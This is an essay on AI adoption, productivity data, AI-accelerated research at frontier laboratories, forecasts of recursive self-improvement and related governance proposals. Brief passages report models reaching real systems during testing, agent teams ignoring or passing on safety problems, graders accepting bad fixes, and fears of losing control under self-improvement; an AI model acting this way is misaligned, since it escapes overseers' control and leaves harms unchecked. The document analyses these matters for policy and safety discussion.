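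Agents make hours harder to interpret. A programmer may spend ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night. The amount of finished work that people keep is probably a better measure, and it can be much smaller than the amount the agent produces. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports a study of open-source developers who agreed to have their sessions recorded. Only 44% of the code their agents wrote ended up in the versions they saved. The Stanford AI Index's low figure for agents in business suggests that few firms outside programming have handed much work to agents.

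Few firms have noticed large effects either. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, as Tabarrok notes, although far fewer firms used AI then. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

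### The productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the national figures show no productivity boom from AI.

Productivity statistics might not show a gain yet even if AI were helping. Narayanan and Kapoor convert the 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours spent using AI into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that each hour with AI produces about 25% more. At that rate, AI would have to spread to another 4% of all working hours every year to add one percentage point to annual growth. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide smaller gains, and a J-curve would hide them further.

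Economic growth is no better a test, because building AI adds to output whether or not anyone benefits from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist at Harvard, separates the effects of building AI from those of using it. He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, which is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of rising share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. He calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

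### Telling slow adoption from weak models

Low use and small effects fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that slow organisations hold back capable models, and Patel's, that the models can't yet do the job. The two explanations predict different things when only the models or only the organisations can change.

Firms with access to the same models differ widely in how quickly they put them to use, as we would expect if organisations are the obstacle. The start-ups and large companies Amodei describes can buy the same Claude Code on the same day. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge found that firms with better management practices in 2020 were more likely to have adopted AI by 2023, and that this link was more than twice as strong as the one for cloud computing. Well-managed firms may differ in other ways too, and the AI of 2023 was much weaker than today's, but the limits of the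 models alone can't easily explain this pattern.

If weak models are the obstacle, use should jump when an otherwise unchanged organisation gets a better one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes something like this in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*. Two new models were only slightly better than the ones before, but they crossed a threshold. The agent's code had mostly worked but needed close attention, whereas now the agent did what he asked almost every time.

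A small improvement in an agent's success rate can save a programmer much more time if the work also needs less checking. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the programmer spends 20 minutes checking each attempt and 30 more redoing each failure, the average is 23 minutes, which saves 7. If the agent succeeds 98% of the time and a three-minute check is enough, the average is 3.6 minutes, which saves 26.4, nearly four times as much.

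One programmer's experience is weak evidence about firms, and the Census Bureau's series shows no such jumps. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the share of businesses using AI never rose by more than 1.1 percentage points from one survey to the next, though laboratories released several new models in that time. But this measure would miss a jump in use within firms that already use AI. Anthropic's accounts suggest that those firms adopt new models quickly, since most of its revenue comes from its newest models.

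Use can also jump when the product changes but the model doesn't. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching to them automatically, and their use rose dramatically. As the AI as Normal Technology newsletter argues, having a capability available is very different from using it, but removing the need to choose a thinking model took one product release rather than decades.

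Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If that third goes eight times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/24 of the original time, and output rises by about 41%. The observed 30% is not far below that, so special resistance to AI isn't needed to explain the small gain.

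It leaves open whether AI could also take over the other two thirds. Patel could say that today's models are just bad at deciding and testing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a decision, competitors can make it just as well, and people move on to harder ones. They also want law and professional norms to keep people accountable for the result. The claim that people will move on to harder decisions is a forecast about models as much as about organisations, but societies could choose to keep people accountable however good the models become.

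Narayanan's own measurements support Patel's case more than he admits. He and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes consistency, which affects how useful an agent is to the insurer. If an agent always succeeds on dents and always fails on hail damage, the insurer can send the hail claims to people. An agent with the same average accuracy is far less useful if it fails unpredictably, because somebody has to check everything.

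Narayanan lists reliability, regulation, tacit knowledge and old software among the obstacles that laboratories won't solve with the next release. But reliability depends largely on the model and the software around it, and laboratories can train for it. If poor reliability explains most of the low use, many firms that look slow are sensibly waiting because the AI system isn't ready, and they could adopt a better one quickly.

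The insurer could find out which problem it has by changing one thing at a time. It might give half of its branches a new model without changing their approval rules, while the other half keep the old model but let trusted shops approve extra repairs. The main obstacle was the old model if the first group starts handing over far more claims, and the rules if the second group does. The insurer would have to deliberately hold the first group's rules fixed, because its lawyers might otherwise relax them as soon as they saw the new model make fewer mistakes.

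## What each view implies for the course of AI

Insurers and hospitals may take years to adopt AI, but an AI laboratory can start using its own model for research immediately. It already has the code and the data, and its managers want the project to succeed. If general models do take over the functions of the layers built on them, progress could become concentrated in a few laboratories while other organizations are still revising their approval rules.

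In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a better model, which then helps more with the next one. How fast this loop runs depends on the parts that AI can't speed up.

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to produce each new generation of models. Its staff spend six months thinking and programming, and another six waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the staff's part ten times as fast, a generation takes 6.6 months. If AI makes that part a hundred times as fast, a generation still takes about 6.1 months. To go much faster, the laboratory would need AI that learns more from each experiment. If AI halved the waiting and made the staff's part ten times as fast, a generation would take 3.6 months.

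### What the laboratories have measured

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. If Claude's share had taken no time and the rest had gone at the old speed, research would have been about 35% faster (1/0.74). But Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

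Choosing what to do next is a large part of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The most detailed outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks (recounted in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were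 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

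In contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI had automated some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's capability index had risen steadily. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports that AI made 91.3% of the changes to DeepMind's code, but that only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

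Then, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. If the term is used that loosely, both statements could be true. AI can help with every step without making the whole process measurably faster, as in the 12-month example, where the waiting time stays the same. The settings may also explain some of the difference, since accelerating research makes a safety report harder to write but helps an interview about new products.

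OpenAI is somewhere in between. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, OpenAI, 2026). It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026), but it expects research as a whole to speed up less than such figures suggest. By November its agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and they failed 75% of the complex programming tasks involved in running models efficiently (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

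### A forecast for 2027

METR's estimate quickly changed some forecasts. The forecasting group AI Futures Project had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if AI caused 80% of a doubling, it was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), five months ahead of their scenario.

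All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. Before this update, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

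The forecast depends heavily on one laboratory and on evidence that outsiders can't check. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 1.23. But recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

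### Practice outside the laboratory

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that a laboratory cut off from the economy can give them little practice at anything except programming and AI research. An AI trained there might be superb at AI research but mediocre at adjusting insurance claims. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The models' test scores would soar while their ability outside the laboratory hardly changed.

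Reed begins by noting that models' abilities are uneven. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct one observed failure. At that rate, correcting 10,000 failures would take about 200 engineer-years.

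Automated researchers could presumably build those environments much faster. Reed answers that they wouldn't know whether they had built the right ones. The internet contains a lot of actual programming, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples, and building a simulated market would require knowing what customers want before they have shown it by buying something.

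Even where automatic tests exist, they can mislead. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. He expects the same problem with continual learning, since researchers can't tell which learning method is best without a varied supply of real problems to test the methods on.

He admits that part of this is guesswork. His argument is most convincing for work like negotiating with body shops, and least convincing where logic or physical observations can show whether an answer is right. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and old weather records were enough to train Google's storm model. METR's finding doesn't contradict him, because it concerns well-specified tasks.

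Reed still expects superintelligence, but through a long and expensive process of using AI and learning from the results. This gives adoption a larger role than either side usually does. Slow insurers would delay the development of capable models as well as their benefits.

### Models that nobody outside can adapt

The strongest models may not reach insurers. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

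If a laboratory doesn't sell a model, hospitals and claims vendors can't adapt it. At first, all the model's value goes to the laboratory, mostly as faster research. Some may reach customers later, if the laboratory uses the model to generate practice tasks for a smaller one or distils it into a smaller one. But the laboratory would choose which abilities to pass on, and rivals couldn't distil the original model because they couldn't query it.

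Internal models also make progress harder to judge from outside. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. That argument fails once internal models are counted. If the best public model is six months behind the best internal one, and the laboratory is moving at twice its former speed, the gap equals a year of progress at the old pace.

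This complicates Krier's argument that customer demand, along with cost, shapes what AI becomes, because a laboratory that builds a model mainly to do its own research is its own customer. But if Reed is right, this also puts the laboratory at a disadvantage, because a model used only in-house gets no practice at anyone else's work.

### General intelligence as a system of many parts

If capability stays spread out, there may never be a single machine that counts as AGI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative, comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service does a limited job, such as translating a letter or pricing a repair. Some services design and test new ones, so the system can keep improving without any single agent that pursues its own goals.

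Drexler returned to the idea around mid-2025 in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, where he admits that he hadn't foreseen how strong and general language models would become. He now sees their role as coordinating specialists, and he treats generality as a specialty itself. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

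His economic argument is about the cost of training. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and a larger model needs proportionally more tokens. A model with ten times as many weights therefore costs about 100 times as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion weights, a developer could train 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together they would have 50 trillion weights, 100 times as many as the large model.

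Much of what those weights store would be duplicated across the small models. If every small model used 4 billion of its 5 billion weights for ordinary language and common sense, the collection would still have about 10 trillion weights for specialist knowledge, 20 times the size of the large model. But a small model may reason too poorly to use the knowledge it stores, and somebody has to find the data for 10,000 specialities. Drexler accepts that such difficulties have held specialisation back. He expects AI to reduce them, for example by helping cardiologists build cardiology models without expertise in machine learning. His forecast therefore depends, like the case for general models, on AI doing much of the adapting.

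A developer can update one specialist, perhaps within days, without retraining the rest. Drexler thinks this shortens the path to transformative AI.

In a post reproduced in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), Krier combines Drexler's view with that of Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. In Krier's summary of Danzig, all three are alien in that they strip away context and reduce the world to standard inputs, such as prices, forms or tokens, which lets them process far more information than a person can. An insurer's claim form, for example, reduces a frightening accident to 30 boxes. Krier concludes that AI will amplify the institutions people already live with, and that governing it will be a continuous political struggle, which no proof of safety before a launch will settle.

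The comparison is useful for thinking about harm that nobody intended, which markets and bureaucracies often cause, but less useful when one agent acts on its own initiative. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached real systems during testing. Krier would have investigators look at incentives rather than human-like intent, but to explain a break-in, they also have to examine what the model was trying to do.

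The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev, Krier and colleagues, in which general capability first appears in a group of agents, raises a different problem for safety testing. Suppose one agent can find weaknesses in software, a second can write programs that exploit them, and a third can rent servers. Each might pass its own safety test, but there would be no joint launch at which anyone tested all three together. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes that agents trade inside controlled "sandbox economies", where agents have reputations, auditors can see transactions, and people can limit what leaves the sandbox. The proposal assumes that developers would accept these restrictions, even though an agent outside the sandbox might be cheaper to run and free to do more.

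### How groups of agents go wrong

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that distributing work among agents creates its own hazards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent. In software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. At the insurer, a pricing agent might notice that a photograph shows the wrong car and assume the fraud agent will deal with it.

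Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, and so did having the coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. This supports Krier's point that results depend on how people organise agents, and the remedies take little effort. But someone must have the authority to appoint the safety lead, which is easy to arrange inside one firm and much harder when the agents belong to ten different firms.

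*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a limited resource, and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

For example, suppose a body shop has 100 repair slots a month, and ten insurers need ten each. Each insurer's agent tries to book 12, to be safe. The first eight get 96 slots between them, the ninth gets four and the last gets none. The last two insurers then have 16 cars waiting, while the first eight leave 16 slots unused. One agent booking for all ten insurers would fill every slot.

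That agent would also know every insurer's claims and how much each would pay, so the insurers have good reasons not to share an agent. They could instead agree on rules, such as a charge for unused bookings. Results from four simulations count against the idea that a world of many agents is safe simply because no single agent controls it. But they don't show how large the problem would be in a real market, where people have had a long time to invent such rules.

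### What governments should watch

People who expect progress to build up inside laboratories want governments to scrutinize the work done there, including models that no customer has seen. Amodei proposed on 30 November that Congress make laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one, according to Huxiu. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for a gradual cap on the intelligence of the most advanced systems. If a laboratory produces a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave about 30 days to use each model for research before the next arrives. The laboratory could still use the previous model during the wait, so the rule would slow the use of AI to develop AI without stopping it.

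Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's fear that, under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound "until we lose control of them". Both companies would be subject to these limits, but a rule that slows everyone could also help them keep their lead over most rivals.

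Any such rule needs information that the laboratories now control. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

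Krier, by contrast, thinks policymakers should examine particular markets, sectors and products, because no single regulator can oversee "intelligence", any more than one could oversee "the economy". Under this approach, the insurance regulator would check whether the car insurer's agent settles claims fairly, whichever model the agent uses. Krier still wants people to test models. Drexler adds that limits on computing power become less effective if many small models can do the work of a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, and warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would itself concentrate power.

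Reed thinks the growing attention to internal models may be misplaced, since a laboratory can't get far without the outside world. That is a reason to expect less danger from internal models, but they are still worth checking. An insurance regulator can't see a model that no insurer uses, but laboratories could be required to report their internal models to a government body. This would be a small burden, and if Reed is right, the reports will contain little of concern.

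### Who gains power

If general models win, the main worry is that the companies that own them will have abilities nobody else can match. Competition and customers would do little to limit that advantage if the laboratories stopped selling their best models. Investors are already backing some challengers. Axios names Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI, and Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own designs first. But Google supplies Discovery Loop with money and computing power, so Discovery Loop is hardly a check on the largest companies.

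If practice is the scarce input, the owners of data have more power than most of them realise. Reed says they should use that power, as he thinks Ukraine is doing. He also sees an opportunity for Europe, given its long record in science and industry.

Reed also describes how laboratories might get around the owners of data. A laboratory that needs practice at settling claims could start or buy an insurer, then do the same in another industry. Local knowledge would still matter as much as Krier believes, but the laboratory would own it. A distributed system can also have a powerful centre. Drexler warns that a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources, so we can infer very little about who controls a system from the number of models in it.

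### A shared open model

Countries without a frontier laboratory have to choose a strategy before they know which view is right. Ding's history of industrial revolutions suggests that they should concentrate on skills and diffusion. Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree, but worry that this leaves these countries dependent on foreign suppliers. They propose that a coalition of middle powers, including European countries, fund a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier.

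Its purpose would be to keep the market competitive. If a foreign government or company rationed access to frontier models, or one provider tried to lock in its customers, the coalition would have an alternative. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has published a plan for a similar institution, a "CERN for AI", which would stop releasing its model's weights as the model became more capable, whereas Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the weights to stay open by default.

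They think such a model is probably affordable, though they give no budget. Private investment in AI in China was $12.4 billion in 2025, about a twentieth of the $286 billion invested in the United States, yet Chinese companies still make the best open-weight models. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, a run the size of a frontier run from two years earlier costs about 17% as much as a current one. But to stay two years behind, the coalition would have to increase its spending at the same rate.

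A reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay found their proposal inconsistent. The reader argued that if competition is about to make frontier models cheap and unprofitable, Europe shouldn't spend a lot of money to join in, but should encourage companies that build on those models and gain from their falling prices. Given this objection, the proposal makes sense only as insurance, so its value depends on how likely the outcome it insures against is.

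Suppose losing access to frontier models would cost the coalition $200 billion in a bad year, and the shared model would prevent half of that loss at a cost of $10 billion a year. The shared model is then worth having if the chance of a bad year is above 10%. But if the coalition could prevent $70 billion of the loss by falling back on existing open-weight models, the shared model would add only $30 billion of protection, and the chance of a bad year would have to be above 33%.

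Another critic, who co-wrote the "CERN for AI" plan, no longer supports using public money to compete at the frontier. This critic also thinks open models are falling further behind, is sceptical of strategies that rely on them, and would have Europe build more computing capacity instead. Data centres would be useful whichever models won, but Europe would still need suppliers of models and chips.

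Faster research inside the laboratories makes the proposal more attractive and more dangerous. If the laboratories stopped selling their strongest models, a shared model two tiers behind their internal frontier might be the best most firms could get. But that shared model would later reach the same abilities that led the laboratories' own staff to think their models too unsafe to release, and nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them.
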